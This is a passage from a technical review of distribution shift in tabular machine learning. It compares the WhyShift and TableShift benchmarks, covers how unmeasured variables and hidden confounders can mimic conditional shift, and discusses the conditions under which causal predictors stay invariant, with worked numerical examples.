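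### Benchmarks based on demographic groups

Much earlier work on shifts in tabular data compared demographic groups within one dataset. Liu and colleagues examined five such benchmarks, using the largest group as the source and the smallest as the target. In Adult, for example, the source was white men and the target was nonwhite women. They measured the relative regret:

relative regret = (target error of the model trained on the source) / (target error of the best model for the target) − 1

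If a model trained on white men misclassifies 24% of nonwhite women, and the best available model misclassifies 20%, the relative regret is (24 − 20)/20 = 0.2. Relative regret was small in all five benchmarks and much larger in most of the comparisons between places. They concluded that the relationship between features and outcome largely carries over from one demographic group to another, so a method that does well on these benchmarks may never have been tested on a strong conditional shift.

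Relative regret measures conditional shift less directly than a decomposition does. A model can have high regret because its source contained few cases like those in the target, which is a problem of covariate shift. It can also have low regret after a real conditional shift. Suppose that 40% of people with certain features earn more than $50,000 in one group and 20% in the other. The best prediction in both groups is that such a person does not earn more than $50,000, so a model trained on the first group has no regret for these people in the second. Low regret between men and women is likewise compatible with the unexplained wage gaps that labor economists find, because a moderate difference in pay often doesn't change which side of $50,000 is more likely.

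### The TableShift results

TableShift seems to lead to a different conclusion. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 model types on its 15 tasks and found a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy. They describe this as a linear trend that holds across datasets and model types. It implies that improving a model on the source will usually improve it on the target.

The performance drop had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in the distribution of the outcome, and no clear relationship with the paper's measures of covariate shift or conditional shift. Source accuracy and the change in the outcome distribution together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy.

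The correlation between the drop and the change in the outcome distribution depends heavily on four tasks: public insurance, home equity loans, students' answers and college completion rates. These tasks had the largest changes in outcome distribution and the largest drops, between 11 and 34 points. The drop was below 6.5 points in each of the other 11 tasks.

Gardner and colleagues suggest that covariate shift, more than conditional shift, may explain the part of the performance drops that source accuracy and the outcome distribution do not. They cite a correlation of 0.99 between covariate shift and the change in a model's predictions. But a fixed model's predictions depend only on the features, so we would expect them to change with the features whether or not the features' relationship to the outcome also changed. The correlation is therefore little evidence of what caused the drops.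 Gardner and colleagues call the finding exploratory, and their study did not focus on separating the types of shift.

### How far the two studies conflict

The results on accuracy conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare different things. Liu and colleagues fitted a separate line for each pair of populations. Gardner and colleagues' 0.81 pools all tasks, so it partly reflects the fact that some tasks are easier than others in both populations. A small example shows how much this can matter:

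| | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task, model 1 | 80 | 72 |
| Hard task, model 2 | 82 | 70 |
| Easy task, model 1 | 92 | 88 |
| Easy task, model 2 | 94 | 86 |

Within each task, the model that does better on the source does worse on the target, even though the correlation across all four rows is 0.96. A hospital therefore can't use a pooled correlation to choose among models for one task. The lines fitted to a single pair are more relevant to that choice.

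The results on the type of shift are also partly compatible. The overall frequency of an outcome, P(Y), is the average of P(Y|X) over the mix of cases, so when it changes, the mix, P(Y|X) or both must have changed. A far smaller share of workers earn more than $50,000 in Puerto Rico than in California, so Gardner and colleagues' method would record a large change in P(Y). Liu and colleagues attribute 89% of the performance drop between the two populations to conditional shift. They note that the populations are demographically similar, with white men, for example, making up 33% of the California data and 35% of the Puerto Rico data. Performance drops can therefore be strongly related to changes in P(Y) even when conditional shift is widespread.

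WhyShift is harder to reconcile with TableShift, which found no clear relationship between performance drops and conditional shift. The results may differ partly because TableShift measured changes in distributions, while DISDE measures changes in loss, and the two can differ widely.

The two benchmarks also define their populations differently. Most of WhyShift's pairs compare places, while TableShift often divides people by a personal characteristic closely related to the outcome, such as disability for public insurance or a credit bureau's risk estimate for loan repayment. If the features include that characteristic or close substitutes for it, this division produces covariate shift by design. It also reduces the overlap between the populations, so DISDE would attribute more of the loss to covariate shift.

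Three TableShift tasks compare geographic regions, and their drops are small, at 1.25 points for income, 2.39 for food stamps and 2.58 for voting. All three would have been too small for Liu and colleagues to have counted.

### How the choice of pairs affects the result

Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with large drops. This avoids computing shares of very small drops, which mean little. If the drop is 0.5 points, for example, a conditional term of 1 point is 200% of it. But selecting large drops also favors whichever type of shift varies more. Suppose the covariate term lies between −2 and 2 points in every pair, while the conditional term is close to zero in most pairs and reaches 15 in a few. Any pair that loses more than 8 points must then have a conditional term of more than 6, so conditional shift dominates in every selected pair and in far fewer of the others.

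The selection left out many pairs. Of the 600 pairs in the 12 settings that compare states in census data, 283 lost more than 5 points. For income models trained in California, only 14 of 50 targets did. The evidence therefore supports the claim that large drops between American states usually come from conditional shift, but not the same claim about the average move from one state to another.

The 283 pairs are also not independent, because they come from three tasks and 12 source populations, and an unusual target such as Puerto Rico can appear once in each setting. Zeng and colleagues' 7,650 pairs come from the same three tasks and 51 places. Adding more pairs of states makes the result more precise for American census data but doesn't show whether it holds elsewhere.

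Liu and colleagues compared places and years partly because organizations often train a model where data are plentiful and then use it in a new city or state. They also explain the choice by citing the small regret between demographic groups and the larger conditional shifts between places. The prevalence of conditional shift in WhyShift therefore partly reflects which comparisons they included.

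There is little evidence about shifts over time, which every model in continued use faces. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts TableShift with TabReD, a benchmark whose creators argue that all tabular data is inherently temporal and that researchers should split it by time, especially in industrial applications. WhyShift's 2023 version has six natural pairs that compare years, all for public insurance in New York or California. Performance fell by more than 5 points in four of them, and covariate shift dominates in all four. Four pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support extending the result from places to years.

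### The baseline model and the decomposition

These shares are for XGBoost, and another model could have a different share or no drop at all. Logistic regression was 76.9% accurate in both Mississippi and Hawaii, so it had no overall drop to divide between covariate and conditional shift. From California to Puerto Rico, its average accuracy fell from 80.5% to 73.2%, a loss of 7.3 points, below the 8-point threshold. XGBoost is a sensible baseline because many organizations use it for tabular data, but the counts would probably change with a simpler model.

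The choice of decomposition matters most for pairs whose conditional share is near 50%. Among the pairs that lost more than 8 points, 17% had a conditional share between 50% and 60%. Comparing the two conditional risks on a different mix of cases could move some of these pairs below 50%. Another 70% had a share above 60%, so a modest change in the method would be less likely to reverse their result.

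DISDE could also err in either direction across many pairs at once, since a weak domain classifier can inflate the conditional term and poor overlap can shrink it. The published shares come without confidence intervals or the fraction of each population outside the overlap, so it's difficult to judge which error matters more.

### Evidence from other fields

The 2023 version of WhyShift contains no medical data, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. TableShift has seven medical tasks, including deaths in intensive care, sepsis and hospital readmission. Performance drops by 3.4 to 6.3 points on these tasks, so all seven would fall below WhyShift's 8-point threshold. Gardner and colleagues did not divide these drops into covariate and conditional terms.

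The medical decompositions described earlier are individual cases, and they don't all point toward conditional shift. Feng and colleagues applied a readmission model to patients with heart failure and attributed most of the drop in performance to covariate shift. In Singh and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals, part of the apparent shift came from a variable the hospitals had extracted differently. Such data errors may be common in medical records, and a count of shift types would include them unless someone investigated each case.

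The two studies that found conditional shift in public insurance, by Feng and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues, both used Nebraska and Louisiana, one of WhyShift's seven pairs. They confirm that the result for these two states doesn't depend on DISDE alone, but they add no new populations.

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a methodological commentary, describes how the data a model is used on often differ from its training data, which can substantially reduce its performance. It illustrates the problem with a real case of customer churn, meaning customers leaving a company. Data from one company can show that a shift is harmful, but not how often one type of shift dominates in business data.

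### Why image data may differ

Liu and colleagues expect conditional shift to be less common in image data, mainly because of how people label images. Someone labeling a photograph of a bicycle sees the same picture that the model receives, and the picture usually contains everything needed to choose the label. A bicycle photographed in another country may have an unfamiliar background, but people there would still label it a bicycle, so P(X) changes while P(Y|X) does not.

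A row in a table contains much less of what determines the outcome than an image does. The income task has nine features, and two people who match on all nine can still have very different incomes. Liu and colleagues suspect that the missing features explain much of the conditional shift they found. Gardner and colleagues point out that tabular data usually contain summaries that someone has already extracted, such as counts or coded answers, whereas image models work with the raw signal.

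This argument rests on how the data arise, since WhyShift didn't decompose any image data. Two decompositions described earlier are consistent with it. When Cai and colleagues tested a standard network on newer satellite images, the conditional term was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the drop in tumor detection between hospitals to covariate shift.

The argument depends on people in both populations applying the same labels to the same images. If pathologists at two hospitals use different thresholds for calling tissue cancerous, identical images will have different labels. A model trained at one hospital will then face conditional shift at the other, even though the images contain all the relevant information. The argument is weaker when the label is a later outcome, such as whether a patient survives, because a scan, like a table, may leave out much of what determines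 that outcome.

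## Unmeasured variables that look like conditional shift

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features explain much of the conditional shift in their census data. Two groups with the same recorded features can differ in an unrecorded one. If that feature affects the outcome, the outcome will be more common in one group than in the other, even though it arises in the same way in both.

### The effect of leaving out a variable

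Let C be a variable that affects the outcome but isn't among the features X. By the law of total probability,

P(Y | X) = Σ_c P(Y | X, C = c) P(C = c | X)

P(Y|X, C) describes how the outcome depends on the features and on C, and P(C|X) describes how common each value of C is among people with the same features. An analyst who has only X and Y sees P(Y|X), which is the average of P(Y|X, C) weighted by P(C|X). A change in P(C|X) can therefore change P(Y|X) while P(Y|X, C) stays the same.

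Take people with one particular set of features x. Suppose that the outcome occurs for 80% of those with C = 1 and 40% of those with C = 0, in both populations. The share with C = 1 is 0.3 in the source and 0.7 in the target:

Source: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

Target: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

The analyst sees the outcome rate rise from 52% to 68% and records a conditional shift. The unrecorded employer offers in the insurance example also looked like conditional shift, as does an unrecorded skill that adds to the unexplained part of a wage gap.

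The rise of 0.16 is the effect of C (0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4) times the change in the share of people with C = 1 (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4). This limits which variables can explain a given shift. If C changed the outcome rate by only 0.1, it could not account for a rise of 0.16 even if everyone in the source had C = 0 and everyone in the target had C = 1. The effect and the change in share are both taken among people with the same recorded features x. A variable that the features almost determine can't contribute much, however strongly it affects the outcome, because its share at a given x can hardly change.

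Measuring C does not necessarily remove the performance drop. Suppose a team trains a model where 70% of people at x have C = 1 and uses it where 30% do. With X alone, the best prediction at x is that everyone has the outcome. With C as well, the best prediction is that only people with C = 1 have it. That prediction is wrong for 20% of people with C = 1 and 40% of the others, so the error rate at x still rises from 26% to 34%.

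| Features | Error rate on the source | Error rate on the target | Drop | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.16 | Conditional |
| X and C | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.08 | Covariate |

The model that includes C predicts better in both places, and its drop is half as large. The remaining drop is now covariate shift, because people with C = 0 are harder to predict and the target has more of them.

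### Education in West Virginia and Maryland

Cai and colleagues deliberately created this kind of shift by leaving education out of their employment model. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. People who match on the remaining features are therefore employed at different rates in the two states.

This conditional shift accounted for most of the fall in accuracy from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. Cai and colleagues then added education as a feature and trained a new model, again only on people in West Virginia. It was 70% accurate in Maryland. They point out that adding a feature can cost less than collecting enough new outcomes to train a model for Maryland.

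The experiment confirms that a missing variable can produce a large conditional term and that restoring the variable can repair the model. We can't infer from it how often natural shifts have this cause, because the researchers chose which variable to leave out. They also knew which variable to restore, whereas an analyst who saw only the decomposition would have to come up with education on their own, because the conditional term doesn't identify the missing variable.

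Part of the nine-point gain may come from something other than a more stable relationship. Education also helps predict employment within a single state, so a model that includes education should be somewhat more accurate in Maryland even if the two states had equally educated populations.

### English proficiency in Puerto Rico

Liu and colleagues tried the same repair on a natural shift. They reasoned that language barriers might affect pay in the region their algorithm had found, because many of the jobs there require communication. The standard version of the income dataset doesn't include English proficiency, so they added it from the census survey.

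XGBoost's drop in accuracy fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points, and most of the reduction was in the conditional term. Target accuracy also rose for all 22 algorithms they tested. The accuracies they plot for XGBoost imply slightly smaller drops, of 9.6 and 1.8 points, but they show where the improvement occurred:

| Features | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 71.8% |
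| With English proficiency | 81.5% | 79.7% |

English proficiency added almost nothing in California, so a team that chose features by their value on the source would probably have left it out and lost eight points in Puerto Rico.

This is better evidence than the education experiment that missing variables matter in practice, because nobody constructed the shift. But it doesn't establish that language caused the difference in incomes. Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico, so limited English is far more common there than in California. A model that learned in California to predict lower incomes for people with limited English would predict lower incomes for much of Puerto Rico. Those predictions would be more accurate even if incomes there were low for some other reason, such as a weaker local economy, because English proficiency would partly indicate where a person lives.

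A more direct check would compare people in the two places who have the same features and English proficiency. If language were the missing variable, about the same share would earn over $50,000 in both places. The smaller conditional term is consistent with this, but the new feature also makes the two populations easier to tell apart, which leaves fewer comparable people. Liu and colleagues say only that the missing feature may be one cause of the shift.

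Liu and colleagues repeated the test with South Dakota as the target and found no significant improvement. This can happen because, by the identity, a variable can account for a conditional shift only if its distribution differs between the two populations among people with the same features. A variable that differs greatly between California and Puerto Rico need not differ in this way between California and South Dakota. They mention the economy, the job market and the cost of living as differences between California and both targets. A team that serves many states may therefore need to collect a different missing variable for each.

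### Hidden confounding as a general explanation

A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that influences both the features and the outcome. In *When Shift Happens* (2025), Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues argue that changes in hidden confounders explain much of the difficulty of using a model on a new population. They aim to explain why standard training often does as well as methods designed for distribution shift. They also aim to explain Nastl and Hardt's finding, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), that models using all available features can outperform models limited to likely causes.

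Their argument starts from what the unmeasured variable, U, influences. If U affects only the features, and the features cause the outcome, a change in U produces covariate shift and leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. If U affects only the outcome, and the outcome causes the features, the change produces label shift and leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. But if U affects both, then P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can all change at once, and methods that assume P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) is fixed are no longer justified. The relationship between features and outcome does stay fixed given U, but the data don't contain U.

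Hidden confounding can even reverse a relationship. Suppose Y = X − 2U, where U is 0, 5 and 10 in three populations and X varies a little around U in each. Within each population, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But the averages of X and Y are (0, 0), (5, −5) and (10, −10), so a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward.

Reddy and colleagues simulated a reversal of this kind. Linear regression on the pooled data got the direction of the relationship wrong, and three methods designed for distribution shift behaved similarly. The regression got the direction right once they added summary statistics of X for each population, such as the mean, as inputs. In the example above, the mean of X equals U, so a model given this mean can calculate Y = X − 2 × (mean of X). Adding a measured variable related to U improved the predictions further, and a model given U itself predicted best.

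#### The theorem

To generalize this result, Reddy and colleagues use mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Write E for the environment a case comes from, φ(X) for the features a model has learned and Ŷ for its prediction. For a hidden confounder that affects X and Y, where either X causes Y or Y causes X, their central theorem is

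I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

The first term on the right is the information the features carry about the outcome within environments. The second is the information in the features that the prediction does not use. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn the relationships specific to each environment instead of one relationship for all.

The equation can hold only if the features carry as much information about the outcome within environments as they do in the pooled data, which isn't true in general. Suppose two environments are equally large, with U = 0 for everyone in the first and U = 1 for everyone in the second. X is 1 for 10% of people in the first and 90% in the second, and the probability of the outcome is 0.1 + 0.1X + 0.7U. Within either environment, X changes the outcome rate by only 0.1 and carries about 0.006 bits of information about the outcome.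 In the pooled data, the outcome rate is 0.83 when X = 1 and 0.17 when X = 0, so X carries 0.34 bits, mostly because it helps predict the environment.

The proof wrongly infers the size of dependencies from a causal graph. For the case where X causes Y, it assumes that holding the outcome fixed must strengthen the link between features and environment, because the outcome is a common effect of X and U. In the example, doing so weakens that link from 0.53 to 0.19 bits. The general recommendation to learn separate relationships depends on this theorem, but the argument that hidden confounders can disturb all four distributions does not.

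#### The evidence from real data

Reddy and colleagues looked for hidden confounding in eight datasets from TableShift. They estimated the mutual information between the environment and each of the four distributions, found that all four estimates were significantly above zero, and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. But all four distributions would also change if the mix of cases and the mechanism behind the outcome changed separately, even with no hidden variable.

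The estimates of conditional shift in the May 2025 version are also too large to be correct. As Gardner and colleagues state, every TableShift task has a yes-or-no outcome, and nothing can carry more than one bit of information about such an outcome. Seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13 bits. The other three estimates for each dataset imply a different figure, because the rules of mutual information require

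I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E)

For hospital readmission, the right-hand side is 0.068 + 0.107 − 0.097 = 0.078 bits, while the reported estimate is 2.032 bits. The same calculation gives 0.02 to 0.42 bits across the eight datasets. If the other estimates are sound, conditional shift may still be present in every dataset, but it is much weaker than reported.

The accuracy results don't depend on these estimates. Reddy and colleagues trained five methods on three nested sets of features: clear causes of the outcome, a larger set that adds plausible causes, and everything available. XGBoost's average accuracy in new environments was 69.9% with the clear causes, 76.7% with the plausible ones added and 77.0% with all features. Adding the remaining features helped only two of the five methods. Most of the benefit therefore came from features that may be causes, which is consistent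 with the smallest set leaving out something important, but doesn't show that the missing causes were confounders.

In another simulation, adding more measured variables influenced by U reduced both the prediction error and the conditional shift. For the real datasets, Reddy and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest possible hidden confounders. Its suggestions, such as state economic policies for food stamps, are hypotheses that still need to be tested.

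### Other changes that look the same

Cai and colleagues list unrecorded factors, changes in measurement error, and changes in people's behavior as causes of conditional shift. The same identity applies to measurement error in a feature, with C as the feature's true value. Suppose the outcome rate is 0.72 among people who truly have some characteristic and 0.32 among everyone else. The outcome rate among people recorded as having the characteristic is then 0.52 if half of them really have it, and 0.68 if nine in ten do.

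Missing data can have a similar effect. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) lists "missingness shift", in which values are missing at different rates in the source and the target, as a type of shift in its own right. Imagine that 20% of a hospital's patients have a serious condition. Of these, 60% are later readmitted, compared with 10% of the rest. If doctors order a certain test for all patients with the condition and nobody else, a blank test result goes with a readmission rate of 10%. At a second hospital with the same kinds of patients, doctors order the test for only half of those with the condition. Out of 100 patients, 90 now have a blank result, and 10 of these have the condition:

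(10 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.1) / 90 = 0.16

The meaning of a blank has changed, but the patients and their risks have not. In practice the risks may change too, because a doctor without a test result may choose a different treatment. De Aguas, Henckel and colleagues point out in *Causal Inference amid Missingness-Specific Independences and Mechanism Shifts* that common methods for missing data assume this doesn't happen. They propose causal models in which a missing value can alter later decisions and events.

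Hospitals may also record the outcome differently. One may learn of readmissions to other hospitals, while another counts only patients who return to its own wards. Or they may define readmission differently, with one counting returns within 30 days and another within 60.

Selection determines who appears in the data. Selecting on recorded features alone changes the mix of cases but not P(Y|X), as when Cai and colleagues trained a model only on young people. Selecting on anything else related to the outcome can change P(Y|X). For example, a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it approves. If loan officers at one branch also interview applicants and reject those who seem unreliable, its borrowers will default less often than borrowers with identical records at other branches.

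Finally, the mechanism that produces the outcome may have changed. A new treatment may prevent readmissions, or a state may extend public insurance to more people. This is the only case in which people with the same recorded and unrecorded circumstances have a different chance of the outcome.

### Why features and outcomes can't identify the source

All of these changes can produce the rise from 52% to 68% in the outcome rate at x:

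| What changed | In the source | In the target |
|---|---|---|
| An unmeasured variable | 30% have C = 1 | 70% have C = 1 |
| The mechanism | Rates of 0.80 if C = 1 and 0.40 if C = 0 | Rates of 0.96 and 0.56, with 30% still having C = 1 |
| Errors in a feature | 50% of records of x are correct | 90% are correct |
| Recording of the outcome | Records include 65% of outcomes, and the true rate is 0.80 | Records include 85% of outcomes, and the true rate is 0.80 |
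| Definition of the outcome | Readmission within 30 days | Readmission within 60 days |
| Selection | The data include everyone | The data include everyone with the outcome and half of the others |

The last row gives 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.24) = 0.68. The underlying populations can also differ in size so that every row has the same recorded mix of features. The joint distribution of X and Y is then identical across all six explanations, in the source and in the target.

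Any calculation that uses only X and Y must therefore give the same result whichever explanation is true. This applies to DISDE, to attribution to single variables and to the search for regions. More cases would make the estimates of 0.52 and 0.68 more precise but would not help the analyst choose between the rows of the table. The analyst can still use outside knowledge to rule out some explanations as implausible, such as one that requires an error rate no competent records office would have.

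### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most direct evidence is a measurement of C in both populations. The unmeasured variable explains the shift if the outcome rates are 0.8 and 0.4 in both, but not if they have risen to 0.96 and 0.56. But C must have the same meaning in both populations. In Singh and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals, the number of emergency visits looked important partly because the hospitals had extracted it differently. Adding such a variable to a model could create a conditional shift instead of removing one.

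When nobody can measure C, a proxy may help, meaning a measured variable related to it. Suppose that W matches C for 90% of people, whatever their value of C. We can then compare outcome rates among people with the same x and the same W:

| | Source | Target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at x | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| W = 1 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| W = 0 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

The proxy removes more than half of the apparent conditional shift. The rest remains because W is sometimes wrong, so people with the same W are still more likely to have C = 1 in the target. An analyst could mistake this remainder for a small change in mechanism.

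Knowing how accurate the proxy is would resolve this. W equals 1 for 34% of people at x in the source and 66% in the target. If W is right 90% of the time in both, the shares with C = 1 must be (0.34 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.3 and (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.7. But we need some way to learn the accuracy, such as a small sample with measurements of both W and C.

Karlsson and Krijthe, in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, propose a test for unmeasured confounding in studies of treatment effects that combine data from several environments. The test relies on the fact that unmeasured confounding can make mechanisms appear to depend on each other. For example, hospitals may differ in how doctors assign a treatment and in how patients respond to it. If these two things vary for unrelated reasons, knowing one should not help predict the other. If it does help across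 hospitals, that suggests something unmeasured affects both.

Such a test can give evidence against the assumption that no relevant variable is missing, but it can't confirm the assumption, because a confounder may leave no detectable pattern. The test also assumes that the mechanisms vary independently, and it can't be used with only one source and one target, because there is then no pattern to look for.

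Checking for problems in measurement, recording and selection requires knowing how each site collected its data. A hospital can recheck a sample of charts from each site, apply one definition of readmission to both sites, or find out which patients are missing from the records. These checks don't require a new model, and it makes sense to do them before looking for missing variables.

Some differences between populations can correctly be described either as a shift in an unmeasured variable or as a change in mechanism. Reddy and colleagues give the example of food stamps, whose eligibility rules vary between states but apply to everyone within a state. Two states with different rules differ in the distribution of C if we treat the rules as an unmeasured variable C, but they differ in mechanism if we treat the rules as part of how the outcome arises. If C were the name of the state, P(Y|X,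 C) could never change between states, by definition. We can therefore test whether an unmeasured variable explains a conditional shift only if its values occur in both populations.

A model trained in a single state also can't learn the effect of something that never varies there. Zeng and colleagues tried to supply this kind of missing context across their 7,650 pairs of states by giving neural networks a numerical summary of text about each state, such as Wikipedia's section on its economy. The summary was the same for everyone in the source state, so a network trained only there could not learn how the text related to people's outcomes. Without further training on the target state, adding the text improved predictions of income and worsened predictions of who had moved house. After further training on 32 cases from the target, the Wikipedia text improved the F1-score for public insurance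 by 1.4 points on average, but the text again worsened predictions of who had moved house.

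## What conditional shift means for predictors built on causes

According to a long-standing argument, a model that uses only the direct causes of an outcome should keep working in new populations, because causal relationships are more stable than other correlations. Frequent conditional shift is weaker evidence against this than it seems. The relationship between features and outcome changed in most of the large performance drops between American states, but the decompositions that showed this used all the features in a dataset, and the argument concerns only the causes.

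### The invariance claim and its conditions

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen built a method on this argument in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015). They assume that the outcome arises in every domain as

Y = g(parents of Y, ε)

The parents are the direct causes of Y, and ε is noise that represents everything else affecting it. The features can have any distribution. P(Y | parents) is then the same in every domain, provided that three conditions hold:

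1. The features include all causal parents of Y.
2. The domains differ only by interventions on variables other than Y. An intervention here is any change in how a variable arises, whether or not someone made it on purpose.
3. The mechanism that produces Y stays fixed, meaning the function g and the distribution of ε, which must also be unrelated to the parents.

The first condition is slightly stricter than necessary. An unmeasured cause produces no conditional shift if it is independent of the measured parents and has the same distribution in every domain, because it can then be treated as part of ε.

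*Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) explains that, in a linear model, invariance means that regressing Y on its direct causes gives the same coefficients in every domain, apart from sampling error. If the coefficients in the equation for Y change between domains, invariance generally fails even for the direct causes. *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable* (2023) examines this case.

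When the conditions hold, a predictor that uses the correct relationship between Y and its parents has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all interventions on the features, however large. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) proves this kind of optimality for an adversarial setting, where the goal is to prepare for the least favorable new domain. In any particular domain, a model with more features may still do better.

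### A symptom that becomes less common

Suppose that 10% of people have a disease in both the source and the target. Exposure to a chemical is its only measured cause. A third of people are exposed, and 20% of them have the disease, compared with 5% of everyone else. In the source, 90% of sick people and 20% of healthy people have a certain symptom. In the target, only 60% of sick people have it, perhaps because many of them take a drug that suppresses it. The probability that someone with the symptom is sick falls from 0.33 to 0.25:

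Source: 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09/0.27 = 0.33

Target: 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06/0.24 = 0.25

This is conditional shift, but all three conditions hold. The change affects how the disease produces the symptom, and the probability of disease given exposure is still 20% or 5%.

Now compare two models trained on the source. With both features, the most accurate model predicts disease only for exposed people with the symptom, 53% of whom are sick. With exposure alone, the most accurate model predicts that everyone is healthy. The table divides each drop by changing the features first:

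| Features | Error rate on the source | Error rate on the target | Covariate term | Conditional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure and symptom | 0.093 | 0.113 | −0.011 | 0.031 |
| Exposure only | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |

For the model with both features, the conditional term exceeds the whole drop. In a benchmark, this would count as a pair in which conditional shift dominates, even though the causal relationship is the same in both populations. Dominant conditional shift therefore doesn't imply that the conditions for invariance fail.

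If none of the features is a direct or indirect effect of the outcome Y, a difference in P(Y|X) between populations means that either a parent of Y is missing from the features or the way Y arises has changed. This is because, when the features include all of Y's parents, the other features add no information about Y, so P(Y|X) equals P(Y | parents).

The practical importance of the symptom example depends on how many features are effects of the outcome. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of 16 prediction tasks, most of them from TableShift, by their likely causal relation to the outcome. They found probable effects in five tasks. These include Medicaid coverage in the income task and six of the 25 features in the diabetes task, among them high blood pressure and past strokes. Reddy and colleagues also count 11 of the 16 datasets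 as having features that cause the outcome and none that result from it.

Public insurance is one of those 11, and conditional shift dominates in most of the state pairs that WhyShift compares on that task. The symptom example is therefore a weaker defense of invariance for that task, but it could still apply, because Nastl and Hardt class some features, including a person's income, as only "arguably causal," which allows for influence in both directions.

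### Decomposing the loss of a causal model

A more relevant test sets Z, the conditioning variable, to the causal features and uses a model built only on those features. If we condition on exposure but keep the model that also uses the symptom, the conditional term is 0.020, the whole drop, because the symptom has changed among people with the same exposure. The term is zero for the model that uses exposure alone.

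A conditional term clearly different from zero in this test would show that the chosen features don't satisfy the conditions, but not whether a cause is missing, a feature is mislabeled or the mechanism has changed. A term of zero is weaker evidence, since changes in different groups can cancel. It also doesn't show that the chosen features are causes. For example, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms. Only one of the symptoms differs between populations with different skin tones. The outcome has a stable relationship to the two causes alone, and also to the two causes plus the unchanged symptom.

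*Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning (2019)* gives the usual reason for leaving symptoms out anyway. Using them as predictors requires assuming that nothing will ever intervene on them and that the data include all their causes. A team may have good reason to assume this about a particular hospital, but not about every future one.

### Shifts in single features

The evidence closest to this test comes from plots in Nastl and Hardt's appendix. For tasks with fewer than 100 features, they measured conditional shift one feature at a time, after choosing the causal features and running their main experiments.

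*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examined these plots for income, public insurance and voting, three tasks where causal predictors lagged far behind. Many of the features labeled causal or arguably causal had the largest shifts. For income, these included place of birth and race. For public insurance, they included age, difficulty seeing, cognitive difficulty and income. Many features without a causal label showed little or no shift.

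Machlanski and colleagues conclude that some labels are wrong or that unmeasured confounders are present. On that reading, models with all features do better because the additional features supply stable information.

But single-feature plots alone don't support the conclusion about labels and confounders, because invariance concerns the outcome given all its parents together. A plot for one cause leaves out the others, which can then produce an apparent conditional shift, as an unmeasured variable can. If a second cause becomes more common among people with the first, the plot for the first can show a large shift even though the dataset contains both causes, the labels are correct and the mechanism hasn't changed.

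Conditional shift is also hard to measure in the public insurance task, because the task separates the source from the target by disability status, and difficulty seeing and cognitive difficulty are themselves disabilities. One group should therefore contain almost nobody with these difficulties, which leaves few comparable people in the two populations.

The measure's scale is also hard to interpret. For whole tasks, Nastl and Hardt report values from 0.01 for lead in children's blood to about 47 billion for length of stay in intensive care. If the scale also varies between features, a feature with many numerical codes, such as place of birth, could have a high value just because of its scale.

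A small conditional shift may mean only that a feature is uninformative. If a feature is unrelated to the outcome, the outcome's distribution given that feature changes only when the overall outcome rate changes. Nastl and Hardt provide better evidence that some of the other features are useful, because they removed these features one at a time and found that accuracy in new domains fell significantly without certain ones, such as marital status for predicting income and opinions on political issues for predicting voting.

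Machlanski and colleagues also built a synthetic example that shows when each kind of model does better:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a set of features described as non-causal, and s controls the shift. Linear regressions were trained on data with s = 1, then tested on data with s = 1 and on data with s = −1, where the relationship between r and y reverses. The model with all features did better at s = 1, and the model with x alone did better at s = −1.

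We can work out the errors for a simple version in which r is a single feature unrelated to x, b = 1, and both r and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1:

| Features | Mean squared error, s = 1 | Mean squared error, s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x and r | 1 | 5 |
| x only | 2 | 2 |

The model with both features keeps adding r when it should subtract it, so its prediction is wrong by 2r plus the noise. If we read the equation causally, r is a cause of y whose effect reverses, so the label "non-causal" is misleading. The calculation still shows that the better choice of features depends on which relationships change, and we can't learn that from the training data alone.

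### Four explanations for the accuracy results

Nastl and Hardt found that, across all 16 tasks, models using all features were at least as accurate, within error bars, as models using only causal or arguably causal features, in both the original and the new domains. The models using all features also lost no more accuracy in the new domains than the restricted models did, except in predicting hospital deaths, where the causal model lost less because it predicted the majority outcome.

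These results have several possible explanations, which make different predictions:

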